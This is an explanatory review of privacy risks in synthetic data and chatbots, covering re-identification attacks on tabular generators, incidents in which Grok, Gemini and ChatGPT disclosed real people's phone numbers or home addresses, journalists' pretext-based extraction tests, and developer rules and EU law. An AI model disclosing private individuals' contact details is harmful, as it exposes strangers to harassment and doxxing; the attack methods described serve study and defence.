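A synthetic record at distance zero from a training record is an exact copy, but a small distance may be a coincidence, because two ordinary people can have nearly identical records. *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) therefore proposes a comparison with held-out data. The tester calculates the share of synthetic records that are closer to a training record than to any held-out record. If the training and held-out sets are equally large and the share is close to 50%, the synthetic records are not noticeably closer to the training data than to the held-out data.

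This corrects for coincidence, but a distance calculated over all columns can still hide a copied identifier. Suppose a table has 20 columns, all scaled to run from 0 to 1, and a synthetic record differs from a real patient's by 0.3 in each. The distance is √(20 × 0.09), or 1.34. If the generator instead copies the patient's unique account number exactly and the other 19 columns still differ by 0.3, the distance falls only to √(19 × 0.09), or 1.31, even though the account number identifies the patient.

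*The DCR Delusion* (2025) tested distance to closest record (DCR) and similar measures on several kinds of generator. The measures consistently missed leaks, including uniquely identifying values that appeared in the synthetic data. They also failed to show which of two datasets was safer, because distance had no clear relation to the success of membership inference. The paper recommends membership inference attacks instead. The MoneyBall and RealTabFormer results support this recommendation. In RealTabFormer, training a generator to keep its output away from the real records did not stop it from copying digits.

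Deleting every synthetic record that exactly matches a real one can weaken privacy. A generator that produces enough records will eventually produce every plausible combination of values, including a real patient's. Anyone who notices that a plausible combination is missing can infer that the publisher removed it because it matched a patient in the training data.

### Linking synthetic records to people

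The best-known re-identification results concern real records with the names removed. Latanya Sweeney found that ZIP code, birth date and sex could identify 87% of Americans, and Rocher and colleagues later estimated that 15 attributes would identify 99.98%. These figures don't carry over to synthetic data, where no row is supposed to describe a real person. *How Should We Measure Empirical Risk when Synthesizing Population Data?* (2026) divides the remaining risk into learning that someone was in the source data and learning something new about them.

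Some synthetic records do have a particular person behind them. Lautraite, Allard and colleagues (2026), in *Neighborhood Watch*, studied three methods that start from one real patient and mix in values from similar patients. The simplest, SMOTE, picks a point on the line between two patients:

new record = patient + λ × (neighbor − patient)

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If one patient is 40 and the neighbor is 50, a λ of 0.3 gives a synthetic patient of 43, and every other column moves by the same 30%. Avatar, a commercial method, takes a weighted average of several neighbors. Its inventors promised "no risk of reidentification", and researchers have used it to publish synthetic placebo patients from a multiple sclerosis trial. The third, Simulant, takes each value, or group of related values, from one of the neighbors and adds a little noise.

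Lautraite and colleagues tried to match each synthetic record with the patient it came from. They ran the generator on the real data 200 times to learn what each patient's synthetic versions usually look like. For each published record, they picked the patient it most likely came from, who may not be the patient it most resembles. If Maria's synthetic versions usually come out ten years older than she is, a record ten years older than Maria may well be hers, even if another patient is closer in age.

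The table gives the share of synthetic records matched correctly when each method used ten neighbors. The AIDS dataset has 2,139 patients and the breast tumor dataset has 449.

| Method | AIDS, most likely source | AIDS, nearest patient | Breast tumors, most likely source | Breast tumors, nearest patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMOTE | 53.8% | 50.4% | 47.5% | 43.8% |
| Avatar | 29.2% | 4.2% | 10.2% | 0.5% |
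| Simulant | 2.8% | 1.8% | 5.3% | 4.8% |

A random guess on the AIDS data would be right about 0.05% of the time. Among the 10% of matches where the attack was most confident, it was right 54% of the time for Avatar and 86% for SMOTE. The Avatar results are also the clearest evidence that distance misses leaks, since the attack found 29.2% of the links and matching records by distance found only 4.2%, about one-seventh as many.

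These are the highest linkage rates among the recent studies, but the attacker already has the whole original dataset, which the researchers concede hardly corresponds to real life. The figures show that the connection between a patient and a synthetic record survives, which a publisher denies by calling the data anonymous, but they don't mean that a stranger could name 29% of the patients.

Two of their other attacks need less. In one, the attacker has a list of possible patients and knows the publisher's method and settings. For both SMOTE and Avatar, the attacker identified roughly half or more of the people who were in the data while wrongly flagging about 10% of those who weren't. In the AIDS data, correctly identifying someone this way reveals that they have HIV.

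The other attack recovers real records from the synthetic ones alone when Avatar uses only two neighbors, as it did in the multiple sclerosis release. Every synthetic record then lies on a line between two real records. A real record used as a neighbor more than once lies where two of these lines cross, so the attacker draws the lines and looks for the crossings. The attack recovered a significant part of the breast tumor dataset. This result doesn't apply to language models, which don't average records, but it shows how much a method's settings can affect privacy.

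*Balancing Privacy and Utility in Child and Adolescent Mental Health Services Research* found much lower risk in young people's mental health records. Simulated attackers who knew some clinical and demographic details linked records in only 8 of 1,546 cases, or 0.5%. Attempts to single out one patient succeeded in 0.4% of cases when the attack used one column and 5% when it used several. The generator may have been safe, but a low rate is good evidence of safety only against the attacks that the testers ran. Avatar would also have looked fairly safe on the AIDS data if the testers had tried only the nearest patient.

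### Guessing what a table leaves out

An attacker who can't link a record to Maria may still be able to work out her income or diagnosis. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) report the broadest test of this in *SoK*, running 14 attacks against 13 ways of producing a table, on five datasets that include census, health and business records. Their attacks won a 2025 contest organised by NIST, the US standards agency. The attacker has the published table and a few facts about one person. In the main census test, those facts are age, sex, race, native country, education and marital status.

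The attacker trains a prediction program on the synthetic table, for example to guess income from those six facts, and then applies it to Maria. If every correct guess counted equally, an attacker could score well by always giving the most common answer, so Golob and colleagues give more weight to correct guesses of rare answers. Suppose 950 of 1,000 people don't have diabetes and 50 do. A correct guess counts 1,000/950 points for someone without diabetes and 1,000/50 for someone with it, so the attacker can earn up to 1,000 points from each group. Always answering "no" earns 1,000 of the 2,000 points, or 50%.

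On the census table, always guessing the most common value scored about 10% on average across the hidden columns. The best new attack scored 40% against TabDDPM, a generator based on the same kind of model as AI image generators, and 53% against a real table with the rarest rows removed. These scores are weighted, so 40% doesn't mean that the attacker learned 40% of the hidden values. The scores depended far more on the generator than on the attack.

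A correct guess also doesn't prove that the table leaked anything about Maria, because people like her may tend to have high incomes. To separate the two explanations, the team ran the attack on the people whose records the generator had used and on a second group from the same population whose records it hadn't. The split-half audit for text uses the same idea. The attacker knew everything except whether the person's income was high or low, so a score of 50% is no better than guessing.

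| How the table was made | Score on people in the data | Score on people not in the data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real rows, rarest removed | 92.8 | 72.8 | 20.0 |
| TabDDPM | 86.4 | 72.9 | 13.5 |
| Real rows, some values swapped | 81.4 | 68.3 | 13.1 |
| Synthpop | 73.7 | 72.1 | 1.6 |
| MST, epsilon of 1 | 54.9 | 54.7 | 0.2 |
| MST, epsilon of 1,000 | 59.9 | 58.9 | 1.0 |

Synthpop is a conventional statistical generator, and MST is one that satisfies differential privacy. TabDDPM and Synthpop both scored about 73 for how much they revealed about people who weren't in the data. But TabDDPM also memorized people who were in the data, although every row it generated was supposedly new. Measuring only the score on people in the data would show that TabDDPM is riskier but not why.

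The score on outsiders still matters because an insurer could use the prediction against them too. The hospital can fix memorization by changing the generator, but it can only prevent this kind of inference by publishing less about how illness relates to age, income and other attributes.

### Where text and tables agree

Differential privacy gave the most consistent result. In text, the DP-SGD matches split 15 to 11. In tables, the difference between people in and out of the data ranged from −0.1 to 2.1 points across the six private methods that Golob and colleagues tested, all within the range of chance. When Ward and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with an existing private method at an epsilon of 10, LevAtt scored between 0.48 and 0.53 on the tables the model generated. The privately generated data was less useful in both settings. Prediction programs that learned from the privately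 generated tables averaged an AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing, compared with 0.92 for those that learned from RealTabFormer's tables.

The size of the source data also matters, though not always in the same direction. Ward and colleagues found that models copied more from 32 example rows than from 128. The best-performing attacks on TabDDPM's version of a diabetes survey also weakened as the source grew, with one attack's score falling from 75.1 at 1,000 rows to 47.7 at 100,000. In the email experiments by Borkar and colleagues, however, adding more addresses made the existing ones easier to extract. The difference may be because diabetes patients look much alike, so the model can learn general patterns from additional patients, while each additional email address is another string to memorize.

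Only the table studies measured the effect of publishing more synthetic data. When RealTabFormer generated ten times as many rows as it had trained on, LevAtt's AUC rose by up to 0.2. The same is probably true for text, because every extra document is another chance for a memorized detail to appear.

Findings about unusual records seem to conflict, probably because the systems produce their output in different ways. TabDDPM exposed people with rare combinations of traits the most, and rewriting exposed the most distinctive newspaper comments, but the strangest canaries left almost no trace in text from a fine-tuned model. A fine-tuned model that gets an ordinary prompt mostly writes ordinary text, so it rarely draws on its strangest examples, whereas rewriting gives the model every record, including the strangest.

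The same difference may explain why leaks were often worse when a real record went directly into each output. About 96% of the matches for Gemini's rewritten job postings were in the source half, compared with 64% for the fine-tuned Finance model. SMOTE and Avatar, which start from a real patient to make each synthetic one, also leaked heavily. An employee who pastes 32 customer rows into a chatbot and asks for 32 similar ones is using the riskier kind of method, usually without a held-out half to check for leaks.

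## What has been observed in deployed chatbots

A hospital can audit synthetic notes by comparing them with the real ones it holds. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial chatbot because they don't have its training data. Most of what they know about its mistakes comes from people who acted on an answer, typically by calling a phone number in it.

### Asking for a business and getting a stranger

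In June 2025, Barry Smethurst, in the UK, asked Meta's AI assistant in WhatsApp for a train company's contact details, and it gave him a private person's mobile number. The OECD's incident database entry, *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025), lists the disclosure as a malfunction, which doesn't explain where the number came from. The assistant might have recalled it, found it through a web search or invented it. It would help to know whether the number was already on the web and how closely it resembled the train company's own. Even a partial resemblance wouldn't show where it came from, because a model can start with the right digits and make up the rest.

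In May 2026, Eileen Guo of MIT Technology Review reported on people who were getting streams of calls meant for someone else. They included the Israeli software developer whose number Gemini gave out. Gizmodo, summarizing the article, gives the usual assumption that such numbers come from training data. Gemini can also search the web, so the origin is unknown here too. According to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026), Guo's article also covered ongoing research by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva into how people can use chatbots to find personal information about others.

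The source of the phone number is slightly easier to guess in the case of Fernando, the Spanish engineer whom Pérez Colomé interviewed, because both Gemini and ChatGPT gave it out. Two companies' models are very unlikely to invent the same nine digits independently, so they more likely got the number from a common source on the web, whether they recalled it or looked it up.

*‘AI gave me your number’* (Cuthbertson, 2026) reports that for over a month, one person received calls from people looking for a lawyer, a product designer or a locksmith, all of whom had got the number from Google's AI. The evidence is the person's own post on Reddit. If the post is accurate, a mistake about one business can't explain the calls. The model seems to have used the number as a default when it had no better one, much as models keep naming characters Elara. It could have invented the number or picked it up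 from something like a website template that many small firms copied without changing the sample number. Either way, the model might use the same number when asked for test customers, which could put it in many developers' test files.

Google told Cuthbertson that it has safeguards against showing personal content in its AI search features and that it offers tools for requesting removal. The person said a formal removal request had gone unanswered.

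Criminals also plant wrong numbers. Cuthbertson cites the phone company Virgin Media O2, which reported in April 2026 that millions of people in Britain had received fake customer service numbers through AI tools. The security firm Aurascape found scammers putting numbers in Yelp reviews and YouTube comments beside phrases such as "official British Airways reservations number", where AI companies' crawlers would collect them. A chatbot that repeats one of these is accurately copying a real number, but it belongs to the scammer.

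### Asking for a named person's details

Some users ask for a private person's details outright. Harrison Dupré's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* (December 2025) reported a test of xAI's chatbot Grok with the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Some prompts were just a name and the word "address". Grok returned a correct current home address for ten people, an outdated one for seven and a work address for four. In a dozen cases it gave details of somebody else, often as a list of people with similar names. It flatly refused once. It also gave phone numbers, email addresses and relatives' addresses that nobody had asked for.

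Web search best explains these results. Sherman (2026) points out in *Dear Chatbots* that the screenshots show a data broker, a company that collects and sells people's details, listed as the source of at least some of the addresses. Search also exposes different people than recall does, because a model mostly recalls details that appeared many times in its training data, while a search tool needs to find only one page.

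ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined comparable requests in Harrison Dupré's test. In January 2026, Sherman asked the same three chatbots and Meta AI, "can you provide me with someone's home address?", and all four refused. Sherman's result is weak evidence because the question names nobody, so no particular address is the right answer.

In Gizmodo's May 2026 test, journalist Matt Novak asked five assistants for his own phone number. ChatGPT gave one that he had used for many years but no longer has, and said it couldn't verify whether the number was current. The source appears to have been a PDF of a records request Novak made to a US government agency in 2016, so web search is again the best explanation. ChatGPT also gave his old home address, which was in the same document. When Novak asked for another number in California, it gave one for a different Matt Novak in the Los Angeles area.

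Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini declined to give Novak's phone number. Grok still refused when he insisted that it was a matter of life and death, as did Claude when he posed as someone who had been given the number by Novak and forgotten it. But Perplexity gave out his username on the messaging app Signal, and when he typed in a number that he gives out freely, Gemini correctly named him as the owner.

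A test on one person can prove that an assistant sometimes discloses a private number, as ChatGPT did, but not that an assistant is safe. An assistant that disclosed details in 95% of requests would still refuse one in 20, so a single refusal rules out only disclosure rates above 95%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 33 refusals in a row, the upper limit on the disclosure rate would fall to about 9%. A journalist is also an unusual subject, with more public documents and published contact details than most people.

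The results also go out of date quickly. Grok gave out addresses in December but refused to give Novak's phone number in May. ChatGPT had refused Harrison Dupré but gave Novak's number. The companies may have changed their products in between, or the assistants may treat phone numbers differently from addresses.

### What models associate with ordinary names

Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, tested many more people with LMP2 (Language Model Privacy Probe), a tool they built. It covers 50 kinds of personal detail, from eye color to phone number. For each one, it takes up to five versions of an unfinished sentence, such as "Jane Doe lives in", adds the first two characters of a possible answer, and tells the model to complete the last word. It tries each version with the true answer's first two characters and with 20 random pairs, which makes at least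 105 prompts for each detail.

The software ranks the model's answers by how often they occur and how probable they are, adjusting for how readily the model gives the same answer about an unnamed person. It also calculates a confidence score, which is high when the answers converge on one value.

Staufer and Morehouse first ran this procedure on eight models, using the names of 100 famous people and 100 invented names. Three were small open models (Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B) and five were commercial (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini Flash 2.0, Grok-3 and Cohere's Command A). They measured accuracy by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of true answers it finds. On the famous names, Grok-3 scored 0.54 and GPT-5 scored 0.47, while the small models averaged 0.22. The commercial models were often right more than 80% of the time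 about a famous person's religion, political party or sexual orientation.

Recall best explains some of these answers. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were right about famous people's dates of birth at least 83% of the time. Even if the two characters in the prompt revealed the day, a model that was guessing would get the month and year right only about once in 1,200 tries.

The models' confidence was lower for the invented names, but they sometimes gave a default answer. Many kept answering "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1", the country code for the US and Canada, for phone number.

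To study ordinary people, Staufer and Morehouse recruited 458 EU residents. In a survey of 155 of them, 60% wanted to try a tool like LMP2, and respondents most feared that a model would produce their phone number, home and medical condition. The other 303, from 19 countries, used LMP2 with GPT-4o. Each picked three personal details, entered the true values and judged the model's guesses. The top guess was right 45% of the time. GPT-4o reached at least 60% accuracy on 11 of the 50 details, although three of those results are based on ten people or fewer.

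| Detail | People who chose it | GPT-4o's top guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% |
| Eye color | 54 | 72% |
| Place of birth | 39 | 38% |
| Residence | 24 | 29% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% |
| Height | 47 | 0% |
| Medical condition | 9 | 0% |
| Phone number | 4 | 0% |

The model did best on details with few possible values, which it can often infer from a name. Accuracy was 50% among people who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28% among those who didn't. Recall or something close to it may also play a part, because accuracy was 61% for details that participants had seen or put online and 32% for the rest.

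Staufer and Morehouse doubt that GPT-4o was simply giving the most common answer, since it also did well on less common traits such as blue eyes. But the two-character hints could also explain this result. Some prompts for a blue-eyed participant end in "bl", while "br", for brown, never appears among the random pairs because they always contain a vowel. The comparison with an unnamed person should cancel part of this advantage, but the ranking gives more weight to how often an answer occurs. Luo and colleagues found the same problem with phone numbers when the prompt already contained most of the answer.

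The figures for traits with few possible values are therefore probably too high. The figures for longer answers are probably too low, because the instruction to complete a word often made the model stop early, for example at "New" instead of "New York".

In a follow-up paper, *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that a correct answer alone can't show how the model arrived at it. The model may have memorized a specific record, inferred the trait from cues, combined indirect clues in its training data or relied on what is common in the population. They therefore asked participants whether the information was online, which helps to interpret an answer but doesn't prove its source.

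Participants considered 4% of the outputs a privacy violation, were unsure about 9% and had no objection to the other 87%. Even so, 72% of participants wanted popular models to erase or correct personal data the models generate about them. Some said the data was theirs to control, and others worried about misuse or errors. Nearly 70% had questions about requesting erasure, most often about how to submit a request.

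The low rate of objections is probably due largely to what people chose to test. Fewer than 3% picked their medical condition or phone number, the details that had worried people in the survey. GPT-4o got none of the four phone numbers right, but four failures are compatible with a success rate as high as about 53%, so the audit gives almost no evidence about the field that matters most in a fake customer record. Staufer and Morehouse also acknowledge that their participants were mostly young and male, and that their method can't predict how often such details come up in everyday use.

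### When the request was for sample data

The people in these incidents wanted real details. The closest reported case of someone asking for invented ones is from 2021, when The Verge asked GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to generate an "About Me" page for a fake person. The result was harmless and otherwise invented, but it included a link to the GitHub profile of David Celis, a real programmer with popular public code. The most likely explanation is that Copilot recalled the link from its training data. Celis said he wasn't surprised, since he assumed that his code was in that data.

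A plausible identifier can also turn out to be fake. BestHub's *When AI Code Assistants Leak Fake IDs* describes an ID number that Copilot produced for a real chief executive. The number had the wrong birth year (1988 instead of 1978) and the wrong check digit. Phone numbers have no check digit, so a similar test can't show that they are fake.

There appears to be no well-documented case in which a request for fake, sample or test data returned a real person's full record, a working password or key, or a live card number. Such leaks are plausible, especially in code. *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* (2024) examines how code models memorize real secrets, such as passwords that programmers have written into public code, but it describes an experiment rather than a leak to a user.

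Such a leak would rarely be noticed. People who ask for a helpline number call it and soon find out if it is wrong. But a developer who asks for 20 fake customers expects them to be fake and loads them into a database without checking. If the test system later texts one of the numbers, the person who owns it gets a puzzling message from an unknown company and probably deletes it as spam.

Checking is also difficult. One random card number in ten passes the standard check-digit test, so a pass doesn't show that the card exists. The developer would have to try to charge it to find out. Trying a password or key on a live service could amount to breaking in. A phone number is easier to look up, but an invented one often belongs to someone by chance. Even a developer who recognized a real customer's record would have a good reason not to publish it, because doing so would expose that customer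 again.

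## What developers' rules and privacy law say

Developers publish rules on how their models should treat personal information, and privacy law applies to the records that models produce. Both were written mostly with real people's data in mind, so applying either to a request for invented customers takes some interpretation.

### OpenAI's privacy rule

OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, a public description of how the models behind ChatGPT should behave. Developers and users can change many of the defaults in it, but not the rules that OpenAI marks as "root". The October 2025 version makes privacy a root rule (OpenAI, 2025). The assistant must not answer requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if the information is somewhere online. It may give out the office number of Toronto's mayor but not her personal cell phone number, and it may list real estate agents in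 Plano, Texas, with their contact details.

A developer who asks for 20 fake customer records is not asking for information about anyone, so this rule gives the assistant no reason to refuse. Neither the rule nor its examples mention invented or test data. A broader rule covers the answer itself and bars the assistant from generating "restricted content", which includes sensitive personal data, except when it transforms material that the user supplied. If a model reproduced a real patient's note from its training data and presented it as fiction, it would break this rule even though the user wanted fiction.

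How the rules apply is less clear when a generated phone number happens to belong to a stranger. The model has no way to determine that the number is in use. OpenAI separately lists "execution errors" as a risk, and its examples include sharing inaccurate and damaging information about a person. A chance match seems to fit that category better than disclosure.

In the closest example to the clinic request, a user wants to discuss a partnership with a company called Acme and asks for a list of all its employees with their emails, home addresses, phone numbers, Social Security numbers and credit card details. The assistant should decline to share the private details and suggest another way to approach the company. A flat refusal violates OpenAI's rules, and so does a response in which the assistant collects names from networking sites, generates likely addresses such as first.last@acme.com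 and sends emails to see which ones bounce.

Inventing addresses in a real company's format therefore isn't necessarily safe, because the format may be all someone needs to reach real employees. But the Acme user wanted real people, and someone who asks for 20 realistic entries for a clinic may not.

### When the user supplies the records

The exception for transforming content lets the assistant translate, summarize or reformat private data that the user has supplied directly. In OpenAI's example, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, and the assistant should make it. OpenAI reasons that reformatting the data adds very little risk because the user already has it.

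Even under the exception, the assistant must not infer missing parts of restricted content or use a title or link to retrieve restricted content that the user has only named. Naming a clinic's patient list therefore doesn't entitle the user to whatever the model has memorized of it, and pasting in the first half of a patient's note doesn't entitle them to the real second half, which is what researchers try to extract in the prefix test. There is no exception for a good cause, so a medical researcher gets the same answer as anyone else.

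OpenAI's reasoning is weaker when someone passes the data on. If an employee pastes in customer rows, asks for similar ones and gets several of the originals back, she has learned nothing new, but she now believes the returned rows are fake and may send them to a supplier.

The exception also may not cover a customer database that a company has connected to its assistant, because the employee making the request didn't supply the data and may not have permission to see it.

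OpenAI also says an assistant should never ask about a user's intent to decide whether to refuse. If the intent is unclear and nothing else rules out the request, the assistant should usually assume good intentions and comply. In one of OpenAI's examples of a violation, a user asks a geometry question about a spherical bomb, and the assistant asks whether they plan to build it. Under this rule, the assistant shouldn't ask someone who wants clinic records whether they are planning a fraud. It could still ask how many records they want or which fields to include, because those questions help it do the task.

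### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI published a reorganized Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as a way to help models use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The rules are now organized around five values: the model should serve what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open about its work, help people make their own choices, and act with care.

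Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI left its "red-line principles" unchanged, including a commitment to safeguard people's privacy when they use AI, and kept essentially the same order of authority. Its explanation of what root rules are for now puts more emphasis on preventing models from exposing private personal information. Mowshowitz dislikes this change because it comes with less emphasis on preventing physical harm.

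The protection of private information therefore remains. The alumni directory exception and the ban on questioning users' intent probably remain too, but overall similarity between two long documents is weak evidence about the exact wording of either rule.

The new guidance on unclear requests is compatible with the old ban. According to Mowshowitz, the model should try to cover the possible meanings of an ambiguous request, and ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative where necessary. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the changes, gives the example of an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user when a supplier's bank details change. Similarly, a model could ask whether someone wants invented clinic entries or help with a real file, which would clarify the task without asking the user to prove good intentions.

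The new version also has a section on context, which includes past conversations, stored memories, files and search results. OpenAI's rule is that the model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available" and should respect "contextual integrity", meaning that information suitable for one setting may be out of place in another. In KIberblick's account of OpenAI's example, a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues.

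The same principle would apply if she asked for a sample patient to use in a presentation. A pregnant woman of her age in her city might look invented, but her colleagues could recognize her. The principle also partly fixes the weakness in the alumni directory reasoning, because applying it means considering who will read the output as well as who supplied the data.

Under another rule, agents, which are models that act as well as write, should treat the side effects of their actions as real unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. Suppose a coding agent has invented 20 customers, loaded them into a database and is about to run the text-message reminders. It should assume that the messages will reach real phones, but it could go ahead if the developer told it that the system can't send messages.

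Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show how the model should handle difficult cases. One difficult case is invented data that might match a real person. The pregnancy example doesn't settle it, because the information in that example belongs to a known person.

Models also break their developers' rules, as when ChatGPT gave a Gizmodo journalist the phone number of someone with the same name. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

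### Anthropic's constitution and usage policy

Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. It relies less on specific rules than OpenAI's Spec does, and Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Under the constitution, Claude should weigh individual privacy and freedom from undue surveillance alongside many other values, such as access to information and creative expression. The constitution's short list of things Claude must never do, such as helping to create biological weapons, doesn't include privacy.

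Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine the same message coming from 1,000 different people and choose the best response to all of them. Nearly everyone who asks for 20 fake customers probably needs test data. Most people who ask for realistic entries from a named clinic probably want them for a demonstration or training exercise, but a few may want real patients' details or convincing forgeries. Invented entries would satisfy most of these people without disclosing anyone's records, though they might also help a forger.

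The constitution's strict honesty standards apply to sincere assertions. Claude doesn't lie when it writes a story or plays a role at a user's request, and inventing a customer seems to fall under the same principle. But Claude would be making a false sincere assertion if it told the user that a copied row was invented.

Anthropic's usage policy governs customers' behavior, not Claude's. The version in effect since September 2025 prohibits people from collecting or accessing, without permission, private information such as non-public contact details, health data and confidential data. A clinic's own analyst might have permission to work with its patient list, but a stranger who names the clinic does not. Like OpenAI's privacy rule, the prohibition covers real people's information and doesn't address invented records.

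### When a generated record is personal data

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. To decide whether someone is identifiable, a regulator considers all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given factors such as cost and time. A record that meets this definition is personal data even if the person who generated it calls it synthetic.

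An invented customer's record that matches no real person is not personal data, but a real patient's note that a model reproduces from its training data or prompt is. Partly invented records can also be personal data. EU regulators said in 2007 that information doesn't have to be true to qualify. In 2025, the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection regulator that ChatGPT had described a Norwegian man as a convicted child murderer. The crime was invented, but ChatGPT had the man's home town and the number and sex of his children right. A false patient note that gave a real woman's name and street could raise the same problem, because the GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate.

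A phone number that matches a stranger's by chance is a less clear case. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that information relates to a person if it is linked to them by its content, purpose or effect. An invented row isn't about the subscriber in content or purpose. But if a test system sends a message to the number, the row affects the subscriber, and the developer would have a hard time arguing that the number doesn't relate to anyone.

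Whether a record is personal data may also depend on who holds it. In September 2025, the Court of Justice held that coded records aren't always personal data for a recipient who can't identify the people behind the codes. Someone with the original dataset could link many of the synthetic patients that Lautraite and colleagues studied to the right real patient, but an outside researcher without it might be unable to identify anyone. The same synthetic table could then be personal data for the hospital that holds the original data but not for the researcher.

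### The European Data Protection Board's opinion

The European Data Protection Board brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. In December 2024, at the request of the Irish regulator, it adopted an opinion on AI models trained on personal data. The Board concluded that these models are not always anonymous and that regulators have to examine each one. Some developers had argued that a finished model is anonymous because it consists of numbers, not records.

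A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and very unlikely that someone could obtain such data through queries, "intentionally or not". The second condition covers a developer who asks for sample customers and gets a real one without meaning to. GPT-J-6B would probably not count as anonymous, because it returned real Enron addresses when Makhlouf and colleagues gave it only blank email headers.

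The Board expects developers to keep evidence of their tests, which can include attempts to infer whether a record was in the training data and to make the model repeat that data. Borkar and colleagues' results suggest that running these tests once isn't enough, since an email address can become extractable after further training.

If a model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model itself, but it does apply to any personal data that people later put into it. If the model isn't anonymous, its developer needs a legal basis for the personal data it contains. A company that uses someone else's model should check whether the developer trained it lawfully.

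The Board also lists measures that reduce the risk, including replacing the names and email addresses in training data with fake ones. It considers this especially suitable when the actual details don't matter, as in training a language model. But the fake addresses need to be unused, or the model may learn a stranger's address.

### Regulators on synthetic data

Regulators don't treat synthetic data as automatically anonymous. In its 2023 guidance on privacy technologies, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office focuses on whether people can be identified in the synthetic data and what someone would learn about them if so. It warns that some methods of generating synthetic data are vulnerable to membership inference. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, likewise recommends an assessment to make sure synthetic data isn't personal data.

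Generating synthetic data from real records also counts as using those records. A hospital that gives patients' notes to a model needs a legal basis, even if the synthetic notes are anonymous. A developer who asks for 20 fake customers without supplying any real ones avoids this problem.

These regulators largely let the publisher choose the test, which is a weakness. A company could measure the distance to the closest record, find nothing wrong and conclude in good faith that its data is anonymous, although *The DCR Delusion* showed that this measure consistently misses leaks.

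### The argument that models are not databases

In *LLMs Are Not Databases*, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US research group, argues that regulators are wrong to start by comparing language models to databases. A model has no table of people to look up. Its weights encode the probabilities of word sequences, and most of its output is new text. According to ICLE, word-for-word memorization is rare, happens mostly with text that occurs many times in the training data, and tends to appear when someone is trying to cause it. The group concludes that the law should focus on what a model outputs and how people use it.

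ICLE also argues that personal information in an answer doesn't prove memorization, since it could come from the user's prompt, an uploaded document or a web search, or the model could have invented something plausible. If courts treated every invention as a leak, developers would have to suppress harmless and useful output. Phone numbers support ICLE's argument, because even a model that had memorized nothing would often produce real ones by chance.

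Existing US law mostly works the way ICLE recommends. The health privacy law HIPAA, for instance, applies to healthcare providers, insurers, clearinghouses and the businesses that handle patient data for them. If a clinic connected its patient list to an assistant and the assistant gave real entries to an outsider, the clinic could be liable. If a general chatbot reproduced the same entries from a web page in its training data, HIPAA would not ordinarily apply to its developer, although the patients would be just as exposed.

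Some of the evidence is weaker than ICLE suggests. ICLE cites a rate of about 0.1% from the GPT-2 experiment by Carlini and colleagues, but that figure is a minimum because they inspected only a few of the samples. ICLE also says the people most at risk tend to be those with a large online presence, such as academics and journalists, but its list of frequently repeated text includes email signatures, which often contain an ordinary employee's name and phone number.

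A low rate can also expose many people if a chatbot gets enough requests. As a hypothetical example, if a chatbot received ten million requests for sample records and disclosed a real person's details in one of every 100,000, it would expose 100 people. The share of outputs that contain memorized text therefore isn't enough to determine how many people a model harms.

The Board's opinion partly answers this argument. The Board doesn't claim that a model is a database, and it agrees that what people can get out of the model matters. But it requires developers to show in advance that a disclosure is very unlikely, whereas ICLE would generally hold them liable once a disclosure or misuse occurs. Waiting works reasonably well when a stranger starts getting phone calls, but badly for sample data, where a leak would usually go unnoticed.

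Regulators and courts have also disagreed about what a model contains. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority took a position close to ICLE's, concluding that a language model doesn't store personal data, though its outputs may contain some. But California amended its privacy law that year to say that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case about song lyrics, finding that the models contained the lyrics because simple prompts could make them appear in the output. That was a copyright case about widely available lyrics, so it doesn't decide whether a model contains a phone number that it would produce once in a million attempts.

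## How a model should answer, case by case

The published rules settle extreme requests, such as one for a company's employees with their home addresses, but leave most requests for sample data to the model's judgment. The seven requests below start with the most routine. In nearly all of them, the model can give users what they need, and the risk depends mostly on where it gets the values.

### Twenty fake customers for a sign-up form

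The model will almost certainly invent these customers. When Luo and colleagues asked for contact details in plain language, they got very few memorized ones.

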